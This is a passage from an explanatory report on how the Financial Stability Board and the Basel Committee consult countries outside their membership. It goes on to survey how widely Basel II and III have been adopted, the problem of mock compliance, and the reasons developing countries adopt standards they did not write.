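The second review examined the regional groups themselves. Carolyn Wilkins of the Bank of Canada and Moses Pelaelo, governor of the Bank of Botswana, led a working group of members and non-members from all six regions. They found that members and non-members both valued the regional groups, and that few other regional bodies bring together bank supervisors, market regulators and finance ministries (FSB, 2020). This favourable verdict isn't surprising, since the reviewers were themselves participants. Their proposal that the FSB involve the groups' members early, through working groups,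 surveys and workshops, is more informative, because it suggests that the FSB had often involved them late.

The FSB and the groups also agreed that the FSB would help co-chairs contribute to Plenary discussions, for example by reporting how FSB reforms had affected their regions. The FSB would focus the groups' meetings more on regional matters, hold a forum on emerging and developing economies alongside a Plenary meeting every year (the last was in 2017), and try out a conference for all members of the FSB and the groups. Central Banking's headline, *FSB boosts role of regional groups in decision-making*, overstated the change, because the Plenary still made every decision.

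Some of this lasted. In April 2021 the FSB added a heading to its template for setting up working groups, on "whether and how" non-members from the regional groups may take part. Anyone using the template therefore has to consider including non-members, but can still decide against it. The forum also continued, and Mondo Visione's *Stability Matters* (2025) lists it for November 2025, together with the Plenary in Riyadh, where members discussed risks particular to emerging economies.

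The FSB (2026) appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, governor of the Saudi Central Bank, as Regional Engagement Chair for two years from 10 August 2026. The post was not among the actions that the FSB announced in 2020. His job is to advise the FSB's chair and the Plenary on how best to use the regional groups to support the FSB's mandate. He was the member co-chair of the Middle East and North Africa group from 2023 to 2025. Saudi Arabia is an FSB member, so he is not a spokesman for non-members, though he may be a useful ally.

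The FSB explained the appointment by saying that it could make meaningful progress on subjects such as stablecoins and cross-border payments only with a good understanding of what happens in non-member jurisdictions. A payment from Germany to Kenya has to go through banks and follow rules in both countries, and a stablecoin issuer can be based in a country that has no seat in the Plenary. The FSB had already warned that the G20's targets for faster and cheaper payments were unlikely to be met by the end of 2027. In its work programme for 2026, it planned "a particular push" for regional payment initiatives in dialogue with the groups. Because the FSB needs non-members' help on these subjects, they have more reason to expect it to listen than they do on, say, the capital of the largest American banks.

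### The Basel Committee's channels

The Basel Committee's nearest equivalent to the regional groups is the Basel Consultative Group. It is one of the Committee's four permanent groups and exists to discuss new initiatives with non-members early in the process. The Committee lists participants from 47 countries, 31 of which have no seat on the Committee. The co-chairs come from the South African Reserve Bank and from an association of supervisors of international finance centres, many of them small islands. A separate permanent group, with co-chairs from Hong Kong and the United Kingdom, leads the work on standards, so the Consultative Group can comment early on a standard but does not write it.

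Azerbaijan, Croatia, Georgia, Rwanda and Uzbekistan take part in the Consultative Group although they are on none of the FSB's regional lists. Bangladesh and Ethiopia are not on those lists either, and they don't take part in the Consultative Group individually. The Group also includes 13 organisations, such as the IMF and regional associations of bank supervisors from the Caribbean, the Gulf, and Central and Eastern Europe. Ethiopia's central bank belongs to one of these, the Association of African Central Banks, and Bangladesh's belongs to another, the Islamic Financial Services Board. Such associations help the Committee reach more countries with little effort, but a single delegate who speaks for dozens of central banks can't convey much about any one of them.

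The Bank of Ghana expressed delight at joining the Basel Consultative Group, according to MyJoyOnline's *Bank of Ghana as a member of the Basel Consultative Group*. The Ghanaian news site described the group as a platform for dialogue with non-members of the Basel Committee and for putting supervisory standards into practice. The FSB's regional groups combine the same purposes.

The Consultative Group has issued at least one joint statement with the Committee. The November 2019 statement concerned proportionality, which means applying simpler or lighter rules to smaller or less complex banks. Many non-members have good reason to want this. But according to A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Statement on Proportionate Implementation* (2019), the statement confirmed a role for proportionality that was already in the Committee's own principles. Non-members could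 cite the statement when they simplified a rule, but it did not change the rules themselves.

The Committee also lets eight non-members follow its discussions as observers. They include the central banks of Chile, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Observers have better access than anyone in the Consultative Group, but they are few and the Committee decides whom to admit.

Two other channels reach far more countries but involve less consultation. The International Conference of Banking Supervisors has brought together supervisors from all over the world roughly every two years since 1979. Its size makes it a poor place to negotiate the details of a standard, but it has been useful for endorsing texts the Committee has already prepared. The Financial Stability Institute, which the BIS and the Basel Committee founded in 1999, runs courses and seminars for supervisors. A supervisor from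 Uganda can learn there how to apply Basel III, and may tell the staff what is wrong with it, but the Institute has no part in writing the standards.

Non-members have had a larger role when the Committee wrote a text expressly for them. The Core Principles set out the basics of bank supervision for all countries, and the group that prepared the first version in 1997 included officials from Chile, China, the Czech Republic, Hong Kong, Mexico, Russia and Thailand, none of which was then a member. Non-members had no comparable role in Basel II or Basel III, which the Committee wrote primarily for its own members' international banks. The Committee seems more willing to let non-members help draft a text when the text would be useless without their cooperation.

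### Has a regional group changed an FSB decision?

There is no well-documented case in which a regional group changed an FSB decision. Two episodes come fairly close.

One example is correspondent banking, in which a bank makes payments abroad through an account at a foreign bank. In the years after the 2008 crisis, large international banks closed many of these accounts, often because small foreign banks brought in little revenue and a risk of fines over money laundering. This hurt Caribbean countries badly, since they depend on tourism, trade and money from relatives abroad. The FSB's Americas group discussed the decline in Montréal in May 2016 (Schwartz 2016, *FSB's Americas Group Concerned about Decline in Correspondent Banking Services*). That meeting can't have led to the FSB's plan to deal with the problem, because the FSB had already presented the plan to the G20 in November 2015.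 Caribbean officials may well have pressed the point in earlier meetings. But the World Bank also supported them, and the G20 had taken an interest, so it would be difficult to isolate the regional group's effect even with full minutes.

The other episode is the FSB's work on how its reforms affected emerging and developing economies. The FSB drew on discussions in the regional groups and published the results in its *Overview of Progress in the Implementation of the G20 Recommendations* in November 2014. Emerging economies broadly supported the reforms and had reported no major unintended consequences, but they had concerns about particular parts. The FSB wrote that some of these concerns were leading to modifications and to guidance on implementation. Other concerns remained: small markets doubted that the new rules for derivatives traded outside exchanges suited them, some authorities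 lacked the staff to carry out the reforms, and countries that host foreign banks wanted more cooperation from the supervisors in the banks' home countries.

This is the best evidence that the consultation has had an effect, but it comes from the organisation that runs the consultation. The passage does not link any modification to a particular group or country. It also combines the concerns of members such as India and Indonesia with those of non-members, so the successful complaints may have come from members.

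The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that the groups have no influence. The FSB's guidelines make Plenary and working group discussions confidential and rule out publishing summaries of Plenary meetings. After a regional meeting, the FSB normally issues a short press release that lists the topics. The public record would therefore probably look the same even if a Jamaican official had persuaded the Plenary to drop a paragraph.

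### Advice or instructions?

Before the regional groups existed, critics doubted the FSB's claim to speak for the world. *The Financial Stability Board* (2010), a collection of essays edited by Stephany Griffith-Jones, Eric Helleiner and Ngaire Woods, raised the question of whether a body that left out most countries could be legitimate to them. The regional groups were in part a response to this concern. Since then, critics have said that the groups mainly tell non-members what the members have decided and how to implement it, which lets the FSB say that it consulted them.

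The groups' own rules support this criticism. Under the Charter, one of their purposes is to promote implementation, and they see Plenary papers after the Plenary has met. Members can be asked to promote a policy they had no part in adopting, such as the FSB's rules for crypto-assets. The Regional Engagement Chair's job is to make the groups useful to the FSB.

The FSB responds that the process has become more inclusive. It said so in 2014, citing in particular its dealings with non-members that its reforms might affect, though it admitted that more could be done to support them. It could now also cite the co-chairs' access to the Plenary, the possibility of joining working groups, and the forum on emerging economies. It could add that two-way communication will naturally include some instructions, and that a small central bank benefits from hearing about a rule before its own banks do.

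Both descriptions are partly right, but the critics' is more accurate about decisions. The improvements since 2010 let non-members speak earlier and more directly, but don't require members to take their views into account. They matter most to the few officials who become co-chairs or join a working group. For ordinary participants, the main benefits are probably information, contacts and the chance to persuade a member from the same region.

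The FSB could settle part of this dispute with little effort. Its guidelines already call for a report on how it has dealt with public comments. A similar report on what the regional groups asked for, without naming countries, would show whether their advice has any effect. A count of the non-members in each working group would also help, and the template has included a question about them since 2021.

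## How far do countries adopt the rules?

Most countries outside the Basel Committee have adopted some of its standards, but few have adopted all of them. The last broad count, from May 2018, found that 60 of 100 non-members had the core of Basel III's capital rules. About half of those 60 were in Europe, and EU law required most of these European countries to adopt the rules. The Committee's own members have adopted much more, but often late. In September 2026, nearly four years after the deadline, fewer than half of them had all the final Basel III standards in force.

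These figures count rules, so three steps should be kept separate. A country adopts a standard when it issues a domestic rule based on it, implements the standard when that rule takes effect, and enforces it when its supervisors make banks comply. There are decent figures for adoption and implementation but none for enforcement.

### The surveys

Most of what is known about non-members comes from surveys by the Financial Stability Institute. It first asked about Basel II in 2004, then again in 2006, 2008 and 2010, but published only totals for those years, according to its *FSI Survey* (2012). In 2010, 112 countries had implemented Basel II or planned to, up from 106 in 2008, according to GlobalCapital's *Basel II Implementation ‘Widespread’, FSI Survey Finds*. Without the individual answers, nobody outside the Institute can separate the countries that had implemented it from those that only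 planned to.

From 2012 the Institute published each country's answers and surveyed only jurisdictions outside both the Committee and the European Union. The number of respondents rose from 70 in 2012 to 98 in 2015. The Institute divided Basel II, Basel 2.5 (a set of stopgap amendments from 2009) and Basel III into components, and each country's supervisor gave each component a code from 1 to 5. Code 1 means the country has not published a draft rule, 2 that it has published a draft, 3 that it has published the final rule, 4 that the final rule is in force, and 5 that the component does not apply.

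Supervisors answered the Financial Stability Institute's survey voluntarily and described their own work, and the Institute published their answers unedited. In the *FSI Survey* (2015), 25 of the 98 responses were carried forward from the year before. Supervisors who had adopted nothing also had less reason to reply, so the results probably overstate how common adoption was.

The most detailed study of adoption by non-members uses these answers. In *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (2017), Emily Jones and Alexandra Zeitz, political scientists then at Oxford, divided Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight, and gave a country one point for each component with a final rule published or in force. Their data for 2015 cover 100 jurisdictions.

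### Bangladesh and Egypt, component by component

Bangladesh is a good country to start with because it has no seat of its own in either body's consultative groups. The table applies Jones and Zeitz's rule for Basel II to Bangladesh's and Egypt's answers in the 2015 survey. Operational risk covers losses from such things as fraud and failed computer systems, and market risk covers losses on traded securities.

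| Basel II component | Bangladesh | Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk: standard weights | In force, 2010 | In force, 2012 |
| Credit risk: banks estimate the chance of default | No published draft | Draft, 2010 |
| Credit risk: banks estimate further inputs too | No published draft | Draft, 2010 |
| Operational risk: basic method | In force, 2010 | In force, 2012 |
| Operational risk: standardised method | Final rule published, 2008 | Draft, 2010 |
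| Operational risk: banks' own models | No published draft | Draft, 2010 |
| Market risk: standard method | In force, 2010 | No answer |
| Market risk: banks' own models | No published draft | No answer |
| Pillar 2: supervisors' review | In force, 2010 | Draft, 2011 |
| Pillar 3: public disclosure | In force, 2010 | In force, 2012 |
| **Adopted** | **6 of 10** | **3 of 10** |
| **Reported in force** | **5 of 10** | **3 of 10** |

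A country can have a complete version of Basel II and score only five out of ten, because the methods for each kind of risk are alternatives and a regulator needs only one for each. Bangladesh, for example, had in force the simplest method for credit, operational and market risk, along with Pillars 2 and 3. A score of six therefore doesn't mean that a country has adopted only a little over half of Basel II. To score much higher, a country has to let banks use their own models, which a small supervisor may be wise not to do.

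Egypt's score is less certain. Its central bank wrote that it had deliberately begun with the simple methods so that banks could "fully digest" them before moving on. It also wrote that it was already carrying out the supervisory review under Pillar 2, although it entered the code for a draft.

Other countries' codes overstate what they had done. Bolivia reported a final rule for all ten components, which would be a perfect score, but its supervisor noted in the remarks that the capital ratio did not yet cover market risk and that detailed regulations were still to come. It also dated its standard weights for credit risk to 2003, a year before the Committee released Basel II. Colombia reported that banks' own estimates of credit risk had been in force since 2004, but added that its capital charges for credit risk still followed Basel I. Banks used the estimates to calculate provisions, the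 sums they set aside for expected losses.

Jones and Zeitz report that spot checks of national legislation generally confirmed the survey answers. They also seem to have corrected some answers. Colombia's codes show it allowing internal models without adopting Pillar 2, but they name only Bahrain and Peru as having done so. The dates are harder to check. Jones and Zeitz (2021), in *Global Adoption of Basel Standards, 2004-2015*, built their yearly series from the dates supervisors gave in the later surveys, so an error like Bolivia's would also distort the figures for earlier years.

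### Wide but partial adoption

By 2015, 71 of the 100 jurisdictions had adopted at least one component of Basel II and another 19 were preparing to. For Basel III, 41 had adopted at least one component and 40 were preparing to. *Mind the Gap*, a Global Solutions Initiative policy paper that draws on the same research, combines these groups, reporting that 90 of the 100 were implementing or preparing to implement parts of Basel II, and 81 parts of Basel III. The totals are correct, but 40 of the 81 had not yet adopted any component of Basel III.

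Some of the preparations were also at a very early stage. Aruba seems to be among the 90, because Jones and Zeitz do not list it among the ten jurisdictions that had taken no steps. But its supervisor had written that it was not clear when a draft would be published.

Jones and Zeitz conclude that adoption outside the Committee is "shallow and highly selective". On average, the 100 jurisdictions had adopted 3.5 of the ten Basel II components and 1.3 of the eight for Basel III. But "shallow" is too harsh for many of the Basel II adopters. The 71 jurisdictions that had adopted any of Basel II averaged almost exactly five components, the number a country would have if it adopted a simple version in full. The adopters varied widely, with 15 having eight or more components and 18 having only one or two. Of the 71, 39 had adopted at least one component from each of the three pillars, and most of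 those with components from only one pillar had chosen the capital requirements.

Countries were also selective about methods. Only 19 let banks use their own models for at least one kind of risk, a number that had not grown since 2010. Of the 66 that had adopted any of the capital requirements, 59 had adopted rules for credit risk and 57 for operational risk, but only 38 for market risk. A bank that mostly takes deposits and makes loans has few traded securities, so leaving out the market risk rules may have made little difference in some of these countries.

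"Shallow" fits Basel III much better, because most of its components are meant to work together rather than as alternatives. The surcharge on the largest global banks is irrelevant to nearly all non-members, but even allowing for that, an average of 1.3 components out of seven is low.

| Basel III component | What it does | Adopters in 2015 (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of capital | Limits what counts as capital | 34 |
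| Capital conservation buffer | Adds 2.5% of risk-weighted assets above the minimum | 24 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Requires enough saleable assets for 30 days of stress | 21 |
| Countercyclical buffer | Lets regulators demand more capital in a credit boom | 16 |
| Rules for domestically important banks | Require more capital from banks whose failure would hurt the country | 15 |
| Leverage ratio | Compares capital with all assets, whatever their risk | 13 |
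| Counterparty risk | Covers losses if the other side of a derivative fails | 10 |
| Surcharge on global banks | Requires more capital from the world's most important banks | 1 |

Regulators chose the definition of capital and the conservation buffer most often. Both are fairly easy to add to an existing capital rule. But simplicity does not explain everything, since fewer countries had adopted the leverage ratio than the liquidity coverage ratio, even though the leverage ratio is the easiest component to calculate. Timing may be part of the reason, as Jones and Zeitz date the leverage ratio's introduction to 2013. The counts above contradict *Mind the Gap*, which names the leverage ratio as a simple component that is more popular than the liquidity ratios or the countercyclical buffer.

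Adoption also varied widely by region. All 12 jurisdictions surveyed in the Middle East and North Africa had adopted at least part of Basel II, and nine had adopted at least part of Basel III. In Latin America and the Caribbean, only 13 of 28 had adopted any of Basel II, and five had adopted any of Basel III.

Adoption was much higher among members. By November 2015 every member of the Committee had adopted Basel III's risk-based capital rules, and nearly all had the liquidity coverage ratio in force, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Finalising post-crisis reforms and Basel III implementation* (2015), which summarises the Committee's report to the G20. Membership alone does not explain this gap. Members had promised to adopt the rules and knew that their peers would check, but they also had the large international banks for which the Committee wrote the rules.

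### Which countries adopt more?

Jones and Zeitz also tested which features of a country are associated with greater adoption. They used the Basel II data for 2008, which cover 115 jurisdictions that were then outside the Committee, and the Basel III data for 2015. The table shows how many extra components were associated with each difference between countries.

| Difference between countries | Extra components, Basel II | Extra components, Basel III |
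|---|---|---|
| Bank lending to the private sector higher by 39% of GDP | About 2 | 0.3 |
| At least one domestic bank operates abroad | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Regulatory quality higher by 0.7 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5 | 1 | No clear difference |
| Stock market larger by 131% of GDP | 1.3 | No clear difference |
| Credit information better by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 8 | 0.4 | No clear difference |

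The size of a country's financial sector, measured by lending to the private sector, was the most reliable predictor of adoption. A country with a large financial sector is more likely to have the credit ratings, skilled staff and active markets that the rules depend on. Countries whose three largest banks held a greater share of all bank assets also adopted more of the rules. So did countries that already relied on investors and auditors to monitor banks, which Pillar 3 is meant to encourage.

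The share of assets held by foreign banks made no clear difference to how far countries adopted the rules, and neither did corruption, the number of government-owned banks or a recent banking crisis. The amount of capital that banks already had also made no clear difference, although one might expect countries with thinly capitalised banks to avoid the standards. Jones and Zeitz had expected the result for capital, because many developing countries already required more capital than Basel III does.

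The number of supervisors per bank made no difference either, which is surprising for rules this complicated. But the data on supervisors were poor. China reported 16,546 supervisors and New Zealand reported seven, which suggests that the two countries counted different things.

These results are best read as describing which countries adopt more of the rules. Jones and Zeitz tested most features one at a time, controlling for the size of the financial sector, because the sample was small and the features overlap. A country with banks abroad usually also has a rich economy, a good civil service and trading partners on the Committee, so the regressions cannot show which of these matters most. The next section covers the reasons regulators give.

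### The count of 2018

The Institute surveyed non-members again in May 2018. *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) combines the survey answers with a reading of national laws. All 100 jurisdictions had some version of the Basel capital rules, with 30 on Basel I, 10 on Basel II and 60 on Basel III.

This result is not directly comparable with the 41 adopters of Basel III in 2015, because the two samples are different. The 2018 study includes 20 EU countries that have no seat of their own on the Committee, such as Finland and Poland, and three more that follow EU law through the European Economic Area. The 2015 survey left EU members out, so comparing the two exaggerates how quickly Basel III spread.

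| Region | Basel I | Basel II | Basel III | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Americas | 16 | 1 | 6 | 23 |
| Asia | 7 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| Middle East | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Europe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 33 |
| All | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |

Of the 67 countries outside Europe, 29 were on Basel III and another 29 were still on Basel I, the 1988 accord. In the Americas, Basel I was by far the most common. Adoption grew after 2015, though more slowly than it appears from the headline numbers. In 2015, 21 of 100 jurisdictions had adopted the liquidity coverage ratio. In 2018, at least 23 of the 67 countries outside Europe had, an increase from about a fifth to a third if the two samples are similar enough to compare.

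Hohl and colleagues also used a different test from Jones and Zeitz's. They counted a jurisdiction as a Basel III country if it had the new definition of capital, the new minimum ratios and at least two of the methods for credit, market and operational risk, even if it lacked the liquidity rules and the leverage ratio. Of the 60 Basel III countries, 51 had the liquidity coverage ratio, but only 14 had the leverage ratio and 14 had the net stable funding ratio, which requires banks to fund long-term loans with reasonably stable money. Nearly all the 100 jurisdictions had also modified the capital rules, often for their smaller banks.

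Counting the components a country has adopted can understate the effect of leaving one out, because some parts of Basel III limit the risks created by others. Outside Europe, 15 of the Basel III countries let banks use their own models to calculate capital, which gives banks an incentive to choose models that make their loans look safe. The leverage ratio and the capital floor both limit what banks can gain this way, but only six of the 15 countries had the leverage ratio and none had the floor, so nine allowed banks to use their own models without either protection.

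A country that has not adopted a Basel standard may still have a rule of its own. Hohl and colleagues found that 27 jurisdictions had their own liquidity rules instead of the liquidity coverage ratio, and most of these rules were older than Basel III.

No later count of similar breadth appears to exist, so the best figures for non-members are now more than eight years old. They also date from only five months after the Committee published most of the final Basel III package. It is unknown how many non-members have since put that package into force, but some have moved toward adopting Basel standards. Chile, an observer on the Committee, had adopted none of the ten Basel II components by 2015 because its Congress first had to amend the banking law. Congress passed the reform in 2018, it became law in January 2019, and Chile then began to phase in Basel III. The eight countries of the West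 African monetary union had taken no steps by 2015, but *Mind the Gap* describes their regulators as planning an ambitious adoption of both Basel II and Basel III.

### Members and the deadline they missed

Information about members is much better because the Committee publishes an annual update. The final Basel III standards revise the treatment of credit, operational and market risk. They also include a limit on banks' own models, called the output floor, and a charge for the risk that the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy. Members were supposed to have the standards in force by 1 January 2023.

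| Final Basel III standard | In force, September 2025 | In force, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and output floor | About 80% of members | About 85% |
| Creditworthiness of derivative counterparties | Nearly 70% | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk | Nearly 40% | Over 40% |
| All final standards | About a third | 47% |

Most of the 2025 figures come from the Basel Committee (2025), and all the 2026 figures come from the Basel Committee's latest update. Both sources leave out Russia, which has not updated its progress since 2021. The estimate of a third comes from *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net. It also found that seven of the 28 members still had no draft rule for at least one standard, and that Turkey and India had none of the revised rules in full effect.

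The rise from a third to 47% probably exaggerates that year's progress. Risk.net did its own count, and the Committee reports that the market risk standard took effect in only one more jurisdiction during those 12 months. Since that is the standard most members are missing, the number with the full set of standards cannot have grown by much.

Official statements about members can group those that have adopted the rules with those that only intend to, as the early surveys of non-members did. In March 2026 the governors and heads of supervision announced that about 75% of members had implemented the remaining reforms or would do so shortly (BIS, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). Six months later, three quarters of members had published all the final rules, but fewer than half had them fully in force.

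Members with large financial sectors have also delayed. The European Union has applied most of the package since January 2025 but has postponed the market risk rules to January 2027. The BIS notes in its monitoring of the reforms that European banks therefore report their capital under the final standards for every type of risk except market risk. The United Kingdom plans to apply the package from January 2027, except for the rules on banks' own market risk models, which it plans to apply from January 2028.

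The United States is further behind. American regulators proposed a version in 2023, but banks fought it hard and it never became final. The regulators issued new proposals on 19 March 2026. According to *Basel III*, an article by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, these responded to complaints that the American framework had become too complex and stricter than the Basel standards. The new proposals set no date for banks to comply. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without a date, banks' risk teams will find it hard to get money and staff for the work.

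One member's delay can also cause another's. The European Commission cited uncertainty in the United States as one reason for postponing the market risk rules, because European and American banks compete in the same trading markets. A government that adopts the rules first may put its own banks at a disadvantage, and all the members can see who has not adopted them.

The Committee expects adoption of the final standards to be nearly complete by the first half of 2027. With few exceptions, its members have announced that banks must apply them by April 2027. Even if members meet that deadline, they will have finished more than nine years after the Committee published most of the package.

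### How the Committee checks its members

The annual updates record whether a member has issued a rule and when it takes effect. The Committee also runs peer reviews, in which a team of supervisors from other members compares the domestic rules with the Basel standard and grades them compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The reviews covered capital rules first, then the liquidity coverage ratio from 2014 to 2017, and then the net stable funding ratio and limits on large exposures from 2018 to 2025.

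In December 2025 the Basel Committee gave the United Kingdom its second-highest grade, "largely compliant", for both its net stable funding ratio and its large exposure limits, as Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reported. In 2014 the European Union's capital rules received a lower grade, "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU had exempted many of its banks' derivatives from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption. The Committee can embarrass members with a poor grade, but it cannot fine them or take away their seats for failing a review.

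The reviews also take a long time. The first reports on the leverage ratio appeared in October 2026. The Committee plans to publish reports on the revised risk-weighting rules for the European Union and the United States in 2029, and for Mexico, South Africa and Turkey in 2030.

Non-members do not go through these reviews. Nobody regularly compares Bangladesh's rules with the Basel text and publishes a grade, so its six out of ten is based on its own reporting. Without reviews, non-members have more freedom to change a standard that does not suit them, and they can also more easily overstate what they have done.

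### Mock compliance

A country can adopt a standard in full and then let its banks ignore it. The political economist Andrew Walter called this "mock compliance" in *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis. Strong pressure from the IMF and investors made it hard for these governments to openly refuse international standards. But they were tempted to adopt the rules without enforcing them, because enforcement would have hurt banks and companies with political influence, and outsiders could not easily see what supervisors did from day to day.

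Capital rules are particularly easy to undermine because a capital ratio is accurate only if the bank values its loans accurately. Suppose a bank has $100 million of business loans, all with a risk weight of 100%, and $10 million of capital. Its ratio is 10%, above the 8% minimum. Then borrowers who owe $4 million stop paying, and the bank will recover nothing. If it writes off these loans, its capital falls to $6 million and its risk-weighted assets to $96 million. Its ratio is then 6.25%, and the supervisor should intervene.

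The bank can instead lend the same borrowers enough to keep up their interest payments and report the loans as healthy. If the supervisor allows this, the published ratio stays at about 10%. The country's capital rule still matches the Basel text word for word, and the supervisor can truthfully tell the Institute that the rule is in force.

Disclosure rules should make such tricks harder, which is one reason banks resist them. Jones and Zeitz cite Walter's finding that powerful family-owned banks in Malaysia and Thailand fought requirements to reveal how much they lent to related parties, such as their owners' other businesses.

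Enforcement can be weak even where the supervisor wants to enforce the rules. Jones and Zeitz also cite 2009 research on francophone West Africa, where the regional Banking Commission did not have enough power to make banks correct violations. Other supervisors have the legal power but too few inspectors, or risk being sued by a bank's owners if they use it. These cases look the same as mock compliance in an adoption count, but the remedies are different. More training and better laws may help a supervisor that wants to enforce a rule, but will do little where the government would rather the rule was not enforced.

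Neither the surveys nor the Committee's peer reviews would normally detect these problems, because both mainly cover the rules. Jones and Zeitz recognise this and draw no conclusions about whether banks and supervisors follow the standards. IMF and World Bank teams that assess a country's financial system do examine supervision in practice, but they assess it against the Core Principles, which are much more basic than Basel II or III. Walter's evidence comes from detailed studies of a few countries, so it shows that mock compliance happens but not how common it is. Presumably fewer countries enforce Basel III than have adopted it, but nobody knows how many fewer.

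A country with a low adoption score can still regulate its banks strictly. In 2015 Fiji had not adopted any of Basel II's methods for calculating capital requirements, but its central bank had raised the minimum capital ratio for banks from 8% to 12% in 2010, well above what the Committee asked of its own members.

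## Why do countries adopt rules they did not write?

Countries outside the Basel Committee adopt its standards largely to win the trust of foreigners, especially investors and bank supervisors. Making their own banks safer is rarely the main reason, according to Jones (2020), in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, a collection of country studies. For example, three days after economic sanctions on Iran ended in January 2016, the governor of its central bank announced that he would move quickly to adopt the latest Basel standards. Many foreign companies wanted to explore opportunities in Iran, and its banks looked like the weak point.

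The influence of each group of foreigners varies by country. Direct pressure from abroad seems weaker for bank capital rules than people often assume, and much stronger for rules against money laundering.

### Markets, powerful states and domestic politics

Political scientists disagree about what spreads financial rules. Beth Simmons argued in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) that once a leading financial centre tightens a rule, market incentives lead other countries to copy it if doing so makes their banks look sounder. Capital requirements spread this way. But a country that ignores rules against money laundering can attract deposits from people who want secrecy, so the leading centres have to apply political pressure to spread those rules.

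Daniel Drezner gave more weight to powerful states in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). On his account, the United States and the European Union can largely decide global rules when they agree, because other countries don't want to lose access to their markets. If many smaller countries object, the big powers write the rule in a club and rely on bodies such as the IMF and the World Bank to get the others to adopt it.

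Hyoung-kyu Chey's *International Harmonization of Financial Regulation?* (2014) focuses more on politics inside the adopting country. Reformers may want an international standard because it helps them against local banks and politicians who benefit from the old rules. If the reformers lose, the country may adopt the standard late, or adopt it without applying it.

These explanations imply different patterns of adoption. If markets drive adoption, the countries that most need foreign money or have banks abroad should adopt the most. If powerful states drive it, adoption should follow pressure from Washington, Brussels or the IMF. If domestic politics matters most, a country should change course when different people take charge, even if nothing changes abroad.

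### Eleven case studies

Jones and her co-authors studied ten countries and the West African monetary union, whose eight members share their banking rules. They interviewed more than 200 regulators, bankers and other experts, and traced each case from the late 1990s. They chose only low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where the technical case for Basel II and III is least obvious because most banks are small and lend at home. A country like this that adopts the standards probably has some other reason.

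In 2015, only three of the cases, Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria, had implemented any component of Basel II or III. By January 2019, all except Ethiopia had. The table shows each case's score out of 18 components and the group that did most to decide the outcome.

| Main driver | Cases and components adopted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians' economic strategy | Pakistan 14, Rwanda 10, Ghana 8 | Ambitious adoption |
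| IMF | West African monetary union 10 | Ambitious adoption |
| Regulators | Tanzania 8, Kenya 7, Bolivia 5 | Selective adoption |
| Regulators | Nigeria 6 | Mock compliance |
| Politicians | Angola 5, Vietnam 3 | Mock compliance |
| Politicians' economic strategy | Ethiopia 0 | No adoption |

"Ambitious" refers to which rules a country adopts as well as how many. Ghana and Tanzania both adopted eight components, but Ghana's included at least one of the more complex ones, such as the liquidity rules, while Tanzania kept to simpler capital requirements.

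Politicians and regulators made the decisions, and they usually considered how foreign banks and investors would react. Banks do not appear in the first column because the banking sector in most of these countries is too small to have the power over regulators that large banks often have in rich countries.

The studies are good evidence of how decisions came about, because the researchers could ask the people involved, but they are a weaker test of the general explanation. Jones built her framework partly from these same cases, so it was bound to fit them fairly well. Officials may also give flattering accounts of their own motives. The results may not hold for richer non-members such as Chile or Malaysia, whose banks have more to gain from the rules themselves.

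### Access to other countries' markets

A bank that wants to open a branch abroad needs permission from the host country's supervisor, who may know little about how the bank's home country regulates it. If the home country has adopted Basel standards, the host supervisor has less to check.

Some members have written this advantage into law. In the United States, a foreign bank that wants the wide powers of a "financial holding company" must be well capitalised. If its home regulator has adopted capital standards consistent with the Basel accord, the bank can show this with ratios calculated under its home rules. Otherwise it must ask the Federal Reserve for an individual decision. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a European bank can treat a loan to a foreign bank as a loan to a bank, rather than to an ordinary company, only if the foreign country's rules and supervision are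 at least equivalent to the EU's. Loans to banks often require the lender to hold less capital.

Expanding abroad can change what banks want, as it did in Pakistan. Politicians and regulators there had already pushed through Basel II when the country's large banks began to expand abroad, and those banks then championed Basel III. This fits Jones and Zeitz's finding that countries with banks abroad adopted more of the Basel rules.

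Nigeria is a less clear case. *Navigating global banking standards in developing countries* (Te Velde, 2019), a summary of the research project behind Jones's book, reports that Nigerian banks championed the standards at home to help their expansion abroad. The book itself reports that the push came mainly from regulators and that the big banks welcomed it. The regulators were then slow to enforce the rules because enforcement might have forced them to intervene in several fragile domestic banks.

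Access also matters to banks that have no plans to expand. Angola's banks needed correspondent accounts with foreign banks, which became harder to keep as foreign regulators grew stricter. After a balance-of-payments crisis in 2009, and especially after the oil price fell in 2014, Angola issued many new rules to signal that it was ready to regulate its banks properly. But politicians and their allies still relied on those banks for loans, often without collateral, so Angola left many of the rules unenforced.

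Market access is probably the most convincing motive for countries with large international banks. But few poor countries have them, so market access cannot explain most of the cases in the table.

### Signals to foreign investors

Like host supervisors, investors cannot easily tell from abroad whether a country's banks are sound. A government that wants their money can adopt Basel III to suggest that its financial sector is world-class. This was the main motive in Rwanda and Ghana, whose politicians wanted to turn their countries into regional financial centres like Singapore or Mauritius.

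In Ghana, work on Basel standards advanced under the New Patriotic Party, which wanted to make the country a financial hub for West Africa and had close links to international finance. It slowed under the rival National Democratic Congress, which cared more about steering credit to productive industries and supporting locally owned banks. After the New Patriotic Party returned to power in 2017, it adopted major parts of Basel II and III as part of a radical reform of the banks. Investors and the IMF were watching Ghana throughout, so outside forces alone can't explain the changes. Chey's emphasis on domestic politics fits this case better than either of the other explanations, although the parties disagreed partly over how much they wanted foreign capital.

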